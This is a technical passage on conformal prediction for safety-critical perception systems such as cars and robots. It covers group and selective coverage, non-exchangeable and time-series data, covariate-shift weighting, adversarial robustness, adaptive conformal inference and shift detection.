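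Barber and colleagues proved that, for inputs with no repeated values, no method can make the average interval essentially shorter than this, because the requirement applies to any collection of inputs, however strange. A finite sample cannot rule out that the true value is an exact function of the input. If it is, the inputs where the method fails form one of these collections.

For normally distributed errors, moving from 95% to 99.5% widens the intervals by 43%, which might be acceptable in a car. Smaller groups require wider intervals and more calibration examples. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up one in a thousand inputs, the overall miss rate must be 0.005%. That requires at least 19,999 calibration examples and makes the intervals about twice as wide as at 95%. The intervals grow faster if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

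Engineers can get narrower intervals if they restrict the groups in advance. A natural choice is to require coverage among inputs similar to the current one, meaning all those within some distance of a chosen point. But for images of 100 by 100 grey pixels, compared pixel by pixel, no method can improve on the easy solution with fewer than about 5,000 labelled examples. This lower bound, from Barber and colleagues, assumes continuous inputs and data that are exchangeable but not necessarily independent. Their own method needs considerably more examples to give nearly optimal intervals. A short list of named groups, such as night, rain and tunnels, requires far less data.

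### Errors among the inputs a monitor accepts

A monitor accepts an input when its prediction set contains a single label. The network acts on these inputs, so the error rate among them matters directly for safety, but the miss rate $\alpha$ does not bound it.

In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) explain the problem for two classes. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so if no set is empty, every error is in a single-label set. If the miss rate is 10% and half of the inputs get both labels, then 20% of the single-label sets are wrong.

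With more than two classes, a set of several labels can also omit the true one, so errors may not be confined to single-label and empty sets. In the 2020 experiments on the wall-following robot, Boursinos and Koutsoukos reported 1.6% errors and 75.3% multi-label sets for the ordinary classifier with the nearest-centroid score at $\alpha = 0.01$. The other 24.7% of readings got one label or none. If all the errors fell among them, their error rate was $1.6/24.7$, or about 6.5%. This is an upper limit for single-label sets, because the paper does not report how many errors came from multi-label or empty sets. The classifier without a monitor was wrong on 11.5% of readings, so the monitor probably removed many errors, but an engineer could not promise a 1% error rate for the actions the robot took.

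The limit depends heavily on the score. The triplet network with the one-nearest-neighbour score produced 0.2% errors and 44.3% multi-label sets, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4%.

Reducing $\alpha$ lowers the total number of errors but leaves fewer single-label sets. In image-classification tests by Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, split conformal prediction with a 90% target missed the true label for 9.3% of images and returned a single label for 64.0%. The error rate among single labels could therefore have been as high as 14.5%. A 95% target cut the misses to 4.5% but also cut the single-label sets to 51.9%, so the upper limit on their error rate fell only to 8.7%. These limits are only indicative because the figures are averages over 11 image collections.

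Engineers can bound the error rate among accepted inputs directly if they have enough labelled examples. They fix the monitor, including its threshold, run it on fresh examples and keep the ones it accepts. These are a random sample of accepted inputs, so the binomial calculation for two-level guarantees applies to them. If the network is wrong on 5 of 1,000 accepted examples, the error rate among accepted inputs is at most about 1.05% with 95% confidence. If the monitor accepts a quarter of its inputs, engineers need about 4,000 examples to get 1,000 accepted ones.

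Selective conformal prediction methods instead account for how inputs are selected. Their guarantees commonly concern one of two quantities. Selection-conditional coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the truth, given that the system selected that input. The false coverage rate is the expected share of selected sets that miss the truth. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) controls the false coverage rate, and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends selective prediction to losses other than a simple miss. These guarantees are easy to get wrong. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that an earlier method for data arriving one at a time did not provide the selection-conditional coverage it was meant to.

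Humbert and colleagues also work with data that arrive one at a time. Their method adjusts its threshold only after an input it has selected. The threshold rises after a wrong single label, which makes later sets larger and single labels rarer, and falls slightly after a correct one. The adjustments shrink as the method selects more inputs. In the long run, the share of errors among selected inputs stays close to the target for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. The probability of error on a single decision approaches the target only under further statistical assumptions.

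The method needs the true label after every selected prediction. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity price can be checked the next day, but a car that accepts the prediction "limit 60" for a road sign usually does not receive the true label. A carmaker could check a sample of accepted images by hand, but the corrections would arrive long after the car had acted.

### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

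The simplest way to guarantee coverage within a group is to compute a separate threshold for it, using only the calibration examples from that group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. If those examples are exchangeable with new ones from the same group, the usual rank argument applies, and the miss rate within the group is at most $\alpha$.

The categories can be the labels. To decide whether "pedestrian" belongs in a set, the method compares that label's score only with the scores of calibration examples that showed pedestrians. The car does not need to know the true class, because each candidate label has its own threshold. This limits how often the sets omit "pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there.

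Vovk measured the difference on 4,601 emails, each either spam or legitimate. He used 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target miss rate of 5%. The table gives averages over eight random splits.

| Result | One threshold | A threshold for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors, email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Errors, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
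| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

With one threshold for both classes, the sets missed the true label for spam about two and a half times as often as for legitimate email. Using a separate threshold for each class almost removed the gap but produced slightly more sets with both labels. The method also allows a different miss rate for each class. In spam filtering, losing a legitimate email does more harm than letting some spam through, so a user may want a lower miss rate for legitimate email. A carmaker could set a lower miss rate for pedestrians than for litter bins.

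The main drawback of calibrating each category separately is the amount of data it requires. Each category needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples for a finite threshold, and Vovk suggests about 100 as a minimum for a typical category. If a sign appears in one frame in a thousand, finding the 99 examples needed at $\alpha = 0.01$ takes about 99,000 randomly chosen frames. Engineers can shorten the search by looking for that sign deliberately, provided the examples they find resemble those the car will meet. A two-level guarantee within each category needs even more examples.

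Engineers must choose the categories without looking at the calibration scores. If the categories depend on the input rather than the label, the car must also recognise them while driving. A clock and a light sensor can identify night reliably, but fog is harder to identify. If a second network decides which frames are foggy, the guarantee applies to the frames that network classifies as foggy, including its mistakes, and not to the frames that are actually foggy.

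Dividing the inputs into finer categories brings the guarantee closer to coverage at every input, but their number grows quickly. Splitting six conditions, such as speed, light and rainfall, into ten levels each makes a million categories. Engineers would need 100 million labelled images to have 100 examples in each.

### Overlapping groups

Groups often overlap, since a frame can be both rainy and taken at night. Coverage in each group does not guarantee coverage in the overlap. Suppose that 10% of inputs come at night, 10% in rain and 1% in both. If coverage is 50% in the overlap and 100% elsewhere, it is 95% across all night inputs and 95% across all rain inputs.

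Vovk's messages can also be grouped by how many dollar signs they contain. With one threshold for all messages, the miss rate was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many. Spam can fall into either group, so setting separate thresholds for spam and email does not guarantee equal coverage across the dollar-sign groups.

Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by computing a threshold for every group and using the largest one that applies to the input. A frame taken at night in rain gets the higher of the night and rain thresholds. This guarantees coverage in each group, but *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of computation and tends to give overly conservative intervals.

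Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, fit one threshold function to all the groups together. For a list of groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, the function can take the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^m \beta_j \, \mathbf{1}\{x \in G_j\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \in G_j\}$ is 1 if the input belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. If the basic threshold is 0.70 and the fit adds 0.10 at night and 0.15 in rain, the threshold for a rainy night is 0.95. With one minus the softmax probability as the score, the cut-off for a label falls from a probability of 0.30 to 0.05.

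The fit penalizes errors unequally, as quantile regression does. For each candidate label, the method adds the new input's score to the calibration scores and refits the function. It keeps the label if the new score is at or below the fitted threshold. At the best fit, raising a group's coefficient cannot reduce the total penalty, so at most a share $\alpha$ of the group's scores lie above the threshold. The new example is equally likely to be any member of the group, so the probability that the method leaves out its true label is at most $\alpha$.

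Engineers still have to list the groups, including any overlaps they care about, and each group needs at least about $1/\alpha$ examples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the method and found that it produced sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because of its stronger guarantee. The method also has to be refitted for each new input, which takes more computation than applying a simple threshold.

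*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends Mondrian prediction to overlapping groups that may depend on the label as well as the input, such as pedestrians at night. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses groups to keep average coverage when the proportion of inputs in each group changes after calibration.

### Bounds that depend on the system's state

For a moving machine, the natural groups are often ranges of its physical state, such as its speed or position. Waite and colleagues divide the possible states into $M$ regions and compute a separate limit on perception error in each. Their calibration examples are whole runs of the system. For each run and region, the score is the largest perception error while the system was in that region. The limit $\eta_i$ for region $S_i$ is the threshold of these scores at a miss rate of $\alpha/M$. With $x_k$ for the state and $v_k$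 for the perception error at step $k$, the guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{at some step } k, \; x_k \in S_i \text{ and } \|v_k\| > \eta_i\big) \leq \frac{\alpha}{M}.$$

By the union bound, all the limits hold throughout a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

This guarantee counts runs that never enter a region as successes, so the miss rate among runs that do enter it can be higher than stated. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ is split equally across five speed ranges, which allows each range to miss in 1% of all runs. If only 2% of runs reach the highest range, its limit could fail in half of them. Computing a separate threshold for each region, using only the runs that enter it, would guarantee the stated rate among those runs. For a 1% miss rate, this requires at least 99 runs that reach the highest range, or about 4,950 runs in total.

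The method needs independent runs with the same controller that will be used in operation, and a record of the true state at every step. A simulator records this automatically, but a real car needs instruments more accurate than its own sensors. An optimisation program chooses the regions to make the limits tight where the system spends most of its time. Rarely visited states therefore have little influence on the choice, even if they are the dangerous ones. The program should use different runs from those that set the limits.

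Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, allow the miss rate to differ between regions as long as the total stays within $\alpha$. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the range of states that the system might reach was much smaller than with an earlier method whose limits vary with time. This comparison doesn't measure how often the limits hold in each region.

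### Is coverage good enough in practice?

The impossibility results concern the worst possible distribution, but real perception errors usually vary smoothly with conditions such as light and distance, and a well-chosen score can adapt to these conditions. Engineers can then measure coverage in the groups that matter and may find it close to the target.

Vovk's results only partly support this reply. Over most miss rates, the error rates for email and spam each roughly matched the target, even with a single threshold. At small miss rates they did not, as in the 5% results above. A small $\alpha$ places the threshold among the few worst-fitting examples, which may come mostly from one class. Safety-critical systems need small miss rates, which is where Vovk found the approximation weakest. Adaptive scores do not reliably solve the problem either, as the uneven coverage of APS on ImageNet showed.

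Measuring coverage by group is worthwhile, but small groups give weak evidence. A random test set of 1,000 images contains about 50 taken at night. If the miss rate at night is 1%, there is a 61% chance that all 50 prediction sets contain the true label. If the miss rate is 5%, the chance is still 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate at night is at most 1% requires 299 night images with no misses.

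Engineers can only test the groups they think of, and a failure may occur in a combination nobody listed, such as low sun on a wet road. Searching the test results for groups with high error rates can reveal such combinations, but it also produces false alarms. If a team examines 100 separate groups of 50 images, and every group has a true miss rate of 5%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group shows a miss rate of 14% or more. The team needs new images from any group it flags to find out whether the high miss rate is real.

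## What happens when the data are not exchangeable?

The coverage proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. On the road, this assumption can fail because neighbouring frames from one drive resemble each other. It can also fail because conditions change after calibration, for example when winter comes or a carmaker starts selling in another country. A car's own decisions can also change what it encounters, which raises separate problems. Statisticians have developed several ways to handle non-exchangeable data, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, so an engineer has to judge whether the new assumption is easier to defend.

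### Frames from the same drive

Suppose engineers record 20 drives and take 500 frames from each, which gives 10,000 calibration frames. If it rained on one drive, all 500 of its frames show wet roads. Prediction sets for frames of the same drive therefore tend to succeed or fail together. Let $r$ be the correlation between two frames of one drive in whether the set misses, and let $m$ be the number of frames per drive. For estimating the miss rate, $n$ frames are then worth about

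$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. If $r = 1$, the 10,000 frames are worth only 20. If $r = 0.5$ they are worth 40, and even a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 200. With 200 independent examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000.

Dependence can also distort a test, as the data from the wall-following robot illustrate. The robot took nine readings a second, so the 5,456 readings cover about ten minutes of driving. If researchers put a random tenth of them in the test set, about 99% of the test readings would have a training or calibration reading recorded a ninth of a second before or after them. The test would then measure how well the monitor handles situations it has practically already seen. Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not say how they chose their test readings, so it is unclear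 whether the reported error rates would carry over to a new run of the robot.

They do report that conformal prediction performed worse on sequential inputs in another of their studies. They attribute this to the limited information in a single frame and suggest querying the sensors repeatedly until the prediction set contains one label. However, the monitor selects the frame on which it stops, and the miss rate $\alpha$ does not bound errors among inputs selected this way.

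### How much coverage varies in a time series

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, calculated how dependence affects the coverage that an engineer observes. They consider a threshold set on $n$ consecutive readings and then used, unchanged, on the next $m$. They assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If the dependence also fades quickly enough, average coverage approaches the target as $n$ grows, and the observed coverage has a standard error of about

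$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{h=-\infty}^{\infty} \text{Cov}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_0 \leq q\}, \; \mathbf{1}\{S_h \leq q\}\big),$$

where $S_h$ is the score at step $h$ and $q$ is the true $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores. For independent readings, only the term with $h = 0$ remains, and $\sigma^2$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

Suppose the target is 90%, $n$ and $m$ are both 1,000, and observed coverage is 85%. If the readings are independent, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the shortfall is almost four standard errors and the engineer should look for a fault. If the correlation between misses is 0.9 between consecutive readings, 0.81 between readings two apart, and so on, the variance of the observed coverage is 19 times as large. The standard error rises to 5.8 points, and the same shortfall could easily be due to chance.

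Engineers do not know $\sigma$, but they can estimate it from the calibration readings. Zhai and colleagues split these into blocks of $\ell$ consecutive readings, compute the coverage in each block, and multiply the variance of coverage across blocks by $\ell$. If misses come in clusters, some blocks have many and others have none, so the estimate is large.

*Predictive inference for time series* (2025) reviews a related result, in which split conformal prediction loses coverage at most on the order of $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/n}$. Here $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the past hardly affects the present. If the mixing time is 500 frames and $n$ is 10,000 frames, $t_{\text{mix}}/n$ is 1/20, as if there were only 20 examples. The actual loss may be much smaller.

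These approximations fail when correlations between prediction errors fade too slowly. Zhai and colleagues analysed errors whose correlation over $h$ steps falls in proportion to $h^{1-2\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1. When $\beta$ is below 0.75, observed coverage no longer follows a bell curve, and its spread shrinks only in proportion to $n^{1-2\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.6$, halving the spread requires 32 times as much data.

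### Calibration on whole drives

Engineers can avoid modelling the dependence by treating each drive as a single example. The score of drive $i$ is then the worst score of any of its frames,

$$S_i = \max_t \, s(X_{i,t}, Y_{i,t}),$$

and the threshold is the usual $k$-th smallest of these scores. If the new drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives, every frame in it is covered with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however strongly its frames depend on each other.

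The sample size is now the number of drives. With 20 drives, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1/21, or 4.8%, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99. The threshold also depends on the worst moment of each drive, so the prediction sets can be large.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use a less demanding score for robots. For each calibration run, they find the error level that the robot exceeds in only a small share of time steps, then take a conformal threshold of these levels across runs. Shares of 5% within a run and 10% across runs guarantee that, with probability at least 90%, the error exceeds the threshold in at most about 5% of the steps of a new run. With 20 calibration runs, the threshold is the 19th smallest of the levels.

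The drives themselves still have to be exchangeable. If all 20 took place in one city in June, the bound applies to drives in that city in June.

### Weighting for a change in the inputs

The sign reader has 97% coverage by day and 57% at night. If the share of night driving rises from 5% to 50%, its average coverage falls from 95% to 77%, even though the network and the signs are the same. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the true label for any given input does not.

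Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a shift by weighting the calibration examples. The weight $w(x)$ is the density ratio, which says how many times as common the input $x$ is in operation as in the calibration data. In the example, $w$ is $0.5/0.05 = 10$ for night images and $0.5/0.95 = 0.53$ for day images. For a new input $x$, calibration score $S_i$ gets the probability

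$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the remaining probability, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this weighted distribution. If all the weights are equal, it is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all $n+1$ examples without knowing which one is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under a covariate shift, the probability that a given example is the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted quantile replaces the ordinary one, and marginal coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

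Weighting makes the calibration set less informative because a few examples carry most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

If the calibration set has 950 day images and 50 night images, the effective sample size $\hat{n}$ is 190, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 190 unweighted images. For each new night image, the weighting also places about 1% of the probability on an infinite score. If the target miss rate is below that, every prediction set at night would contain every label.

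A two-level guarantee can require even more data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the density ratio is about 21 in one group of inputs and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively makes the calibration set about 21 times smaller, even though most of the weights are close to 1.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that certain inputs appeared more often. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the original test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. Weighting with the true weights raised coverage of the shifted data to 90.8%.

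Nobody knows the true weights in operation, but engineers can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. They train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, and if it gives an input a probability $\hat{p}$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$. In the wing experiment, this gave 91.0% coverage with either of two classifiers. One classifier sometimes output a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. That classifier also produced some very long intervals. The inputs in this experiment had only five dimensions, whereas a camera image has many thousands. With that many, a classifier may be able to tell June images from December ones almost perfectly, which would make most of the estimated weights extreme.

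This weighting cannot correct two kinds of shift. The first is a shift to inputs unlike any in the calibration data. When a car first drives in snow, no calibration image resembles the new ones, so the density ratio does not exist. The second is a change in the relation between input and label. If hitting a kerb knocks the camera out of alignment, the same image corresponds to a different distance. A related method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe, handles label shift, where some labels become more or less common but the images for each label look the same. Pedestrians may be more common near a school, for example. The weights then depend on the ratio of new to old label frequencies.

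### Fixed weights for gradual change

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses weights chosen in advance, so the engineer does not need to know the density ratio. The engineer picks weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, giving higher weights to examples that probably resemble the new one, such as recent ones. The method divides each weight by $w_1 + \dots + w_n + 1$ to get normalised weights $\tilde{w}_i$, and places the remaining probability at infinity, as before.

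The guarantee uses the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $R$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores and $R^i$ the same list after the new example and calibration example $i$ have changed places. Then, for any data,

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) \geq 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^n \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}(R, R^i).$$

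If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds. Fixed weights therefore do not reduce coverage when there is no shift, whereas badly estimated density ratios can.

For independent examples, the distance in the formula is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example. Suppose engineers collect one example a day for 400 days, and conditions drift so that the distribution from $j$ days ago is at a distance of $0.001j$ from today's. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 40 points, which makes the guarantee useless. With weights of $0.95^j$, old examples have little influence and the allowed loss is 3.8 points. But the effective sample size falls from 400 to about 39, and the threshold is infinite for any target miss rate below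 5%.

The bound depends only on the scores, so a change that does not affect the network's errors does not reduce coverage. If the leaves on trees do not affect a distance estimator's output, the loss of leaves in autumn does not reduce its coverage. A shift can also raise coverage, for example if the errors become smaller over time.

Barber and colleagues illustrate the method with data on electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it. The main weakness is that nobody can compute the total variation distances without knowing the future distribution. An engineer who expects gradual drift can choose sensible weights, but can't state a numerical coverage guarantee unless something else limits the size of the drift. The weights must also be fixed in advance, so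 the car can weight examples by age or by a preset location but not by how much they resemble the current image.

### Worst-case thresholds

If engineers can limit the size of a shift, they can choose a threshold that holds for every shift within the limit. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a limit with two parts. First, every example may change slightly, by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. Then a share of at most $\rho$ of the examples may change in any way at all. The first part could represent a little extra sensor noise, and the second a new kind of vehicle in 2% of frames. In symbols, for calibration distribution $P$ and operating distribution $Q$, there must be a way to pair examples $Z \sim P$ with examples $Z' \sim Q$ such that

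$$P\big(\|Z - Z'\| > \varepsilon\big) \leq \rho.$$

They show that such a shift in images and labels produces a shift of the same form in the scores. This helps because a score is a single number, whereas an image has thousands of values. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the limit on the small change in the score. Let $S$ be the new example's score and $S'$ the score it would have had without the shift, so that $S \leq S' + \varepsilon$ except with probability $\rho$. Then, for the ordinary threshold $\hat{q}$,

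$$P(S > \hat{q} + \varepsilon) \leq P(S' > \hat{q}) + \rho.$$

Computing $\hat{q}$ for a miss rate of $\alpha - \rho$ and adding $\varepsilon$ is therefore enough. With 199 calibration images, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ metres, the threshold for a distance estimate rises from the 190th smallest error to the 194th smallest error plus half a metre.

If $\rho$ is as large as $\alpha$, no finite threshold works. A bound with a 5% miss rate can therefore tolerate arbitrary changes in less than 5% of frames, and a bound with a 0.1% miss rate in less than 0.1%. Systems that need a lower miss rate can withstand less of this kind of shift.

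Earlier methods measured the shift with f-divergences, a family of measures based on the ratio of the two distributions' densities. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that f-divergences cannot describe a shift to inputs that were impossible under the calibration distribution, whereas their measure can. They tested their method on handwritten digits, ImageNet, and a set of wildlife camera photographs, the last of which has a naturally occurring shift.

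The guarantee assumes that the shift stays within the limits $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, acknowledge that nobody can determine the size of a shift without some prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few runs in the new environment or, if no such runs are available, from runs in similar environments. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but an estimate from a few runs can be too low, and the coverage guarantee does not account for that error.

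### Adversarial changes to the input

An attacker may alter an input to make the network fail. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most $r$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to its pixel values. If no such change can raise the true label's score by more than $M$, adding $M$ to the threshold restores coverage. This is the previous method with $\rho = 0$.

The difficulty is finding a small enough $M$, because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's output drastically. Randomised smoothing solves this by averaging the score over many noisy copies of the image. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

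$$\tilde{s}(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[s(x + v, y)]\big),$$

where $v$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the image by $r$ changes $\tilde{s}$ by at most $r/\sigma$, whatever the network. With $r = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the engineer adds 0.5 to the smoothed threshold. If the original threshold kept labels with an average score of up to 0.70, the new one keeps labels with an average score of up to about 0.85. More noise makes the addition smaller, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

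According to Aolaritei and colleagues, methods of this kind tend to produce overly conservative sets, and later work has reduced the problem by considering particular forms of attack. The permitted changes are also very small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, $r = 0.25$ allows an average change of about a sixth of one of the 255 brightness steps. A sticker that changes 1% of the pixel values by 0.5 moves the image by about 19, so the guarantee does not cover it.

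### Adaptive conformal inference

The methods so far need some knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the prediction sets after each error. At step $t$, the method uses a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. The update is

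$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible value, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

These two rules keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, because a set with everything cannot miss and an empty set cannot succeed. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_t (\alpha - \text{err}_t)$. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ stays within its limits, the sum cannot grow without bound, and rearranging gives

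$$\left| \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This bound holds for every sequence of data, without any assumption about its distribution, but it is loose over short periods. For a step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is $0.91/10$, so the observed miss rate can differ from the 10% target by up to 9.1 percentage points. The bound takes 9,100 steps to shrink to one point, or about 15 minutes at ten frames a second. Gibbs and Candès argue that it cannot be much tighter without assumptions about how good the starting level is.

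A larger step size tightens the bound but can make the sets useless. With a step size of 10 and the same starting level, one miss sends $\alpha_t$ far below zero, and the method then returns "everything" for eight or nine steps. The next set is an ordinary one. If it succeeds, the method then returns an empty set, which always misses. Every ten steps contain exactly one miss, so the miss rate is 10%, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.11 percentage points. Yet the sets give the car almost no information, because nearly all of them are "everything" or "nothing".

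A long-run average also permits bursts of misses. Suppose a car with $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.01 drives into thick fog, where its prediction errors exceed all earlier ones. The method misses 12 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the prediction set expands to include every possible outcome. At ten frames a second and 108 km/h, the car covers 36 metres in that time. The burst is longer after an easy stretch of road. If 400 successes in a row have raised $\alpha_t$ to 0.5, the fog can cause 56 consecutive misses, which last more than five seconds. The miss rate over all 456 steps would still be only 12%. Regularly recomputing the quantiles from recent scores can shorten such a burst, but the theorem does not guarantee a shorter one.

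Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily share prices, with a 90% target and a step size of 0.005, and measured average coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They show four stocks, chosen from 12 because coverage with a fixed level clearly strayed far from the target. For one of them, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, this happened during the financial crisis of 2008. Coverage with the adaptive method stayed within the variation expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%. But at the target rate, a 500-day window contains 50 misses, and average coverage is the same whether they are spread out or consecutive.

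*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, using a method that works when the size of the shift is unknown. Relating these bounds to short-term coverage requires the score distribution to be smooth enough, a condition that a sudden change may violate.

Adaptive methods also require prompt feedback on whether each prediction set missed the true value, so they can't be used for most road signs. But if a car predicts where a cyclist will be in one second, it can check that prediction a second later. Cao and Bansal apply an adaptive method to a robot's world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The robot compares each prediction with the next observation, so it needs no human labels. It then assumes the worst outcome within the current error bound and switches to a safe action if that outcome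 looks dangerous.

Their theorem combines the adaptive bound with the limit from whole calibration runs. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the bound is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share allowed within a run and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ the share of runs that may exceed it. For a run of 200 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the last term alone is 46 points. The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, because the method caps the error bound at a limit computed from them. A shift that produces larger errors than any in those runs can break the guarantee.

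### Detecting a shift

Engineers could keep the ordinary bound and watch for signs that the data are not exchangeable. Barber and colleagues mention tests that do this with conformal p-values, which rank each new score among all the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so on average one in ten is at most 0.1.

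The test works like a gambler who bets that small p-values are more common than they should be. The gambler starts with one unit of money, triples it whenever the p-value is at most 0.1, and multiplies it by 7/9 otherwise. If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair, because $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 7/9 = 1$, and the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 is therefore strong evidence of a shift.

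If the share of small p-values suddenly rises to 30%, the money reaches 100 after about 30 examples, and by then a bound with a 10% target has missed about nine times. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a bet designed for that change takes about 1,200 examples, including about 24 misses, to reach 100. These figures assume the bet starts when the shift does. During normal operation the gambler slowly loses money, so change-detection methods restart the bet from time to time, which causes occasional false alarms.

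Such a test needs the true label of each example. It also cannot run on consecutive frames. These are not exchangeable even when conditions stay the same, so they could trigger a false alarm on an ordinary drive. With one random frame per drive, collecting the 30 examples would take 30 drives.

Out-of-distribution detectors work without labels. They raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, for example because its embedding is far from all the training embeddings or an ensemble's members give different predictions for it. They can react to a single frame, but they may react to harmless changes, such as an unusual building. They can also miss a harmful change that leaves the inputs looking familiar, such as a misaligned camera.

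Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car that sees its surroundings from above. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement between ensemble members stayed low even inside the zone, because all of them had learned the same outdated dynamics. The error between predicted and observed states, however, rose as soon as the car entered the zone. In the runs they illustrate, the safety method based on this error steered the car away from an obstacle in time, while the comparison methods let the car hit it. The error signal appears only after at least one prediction has gone wrong.

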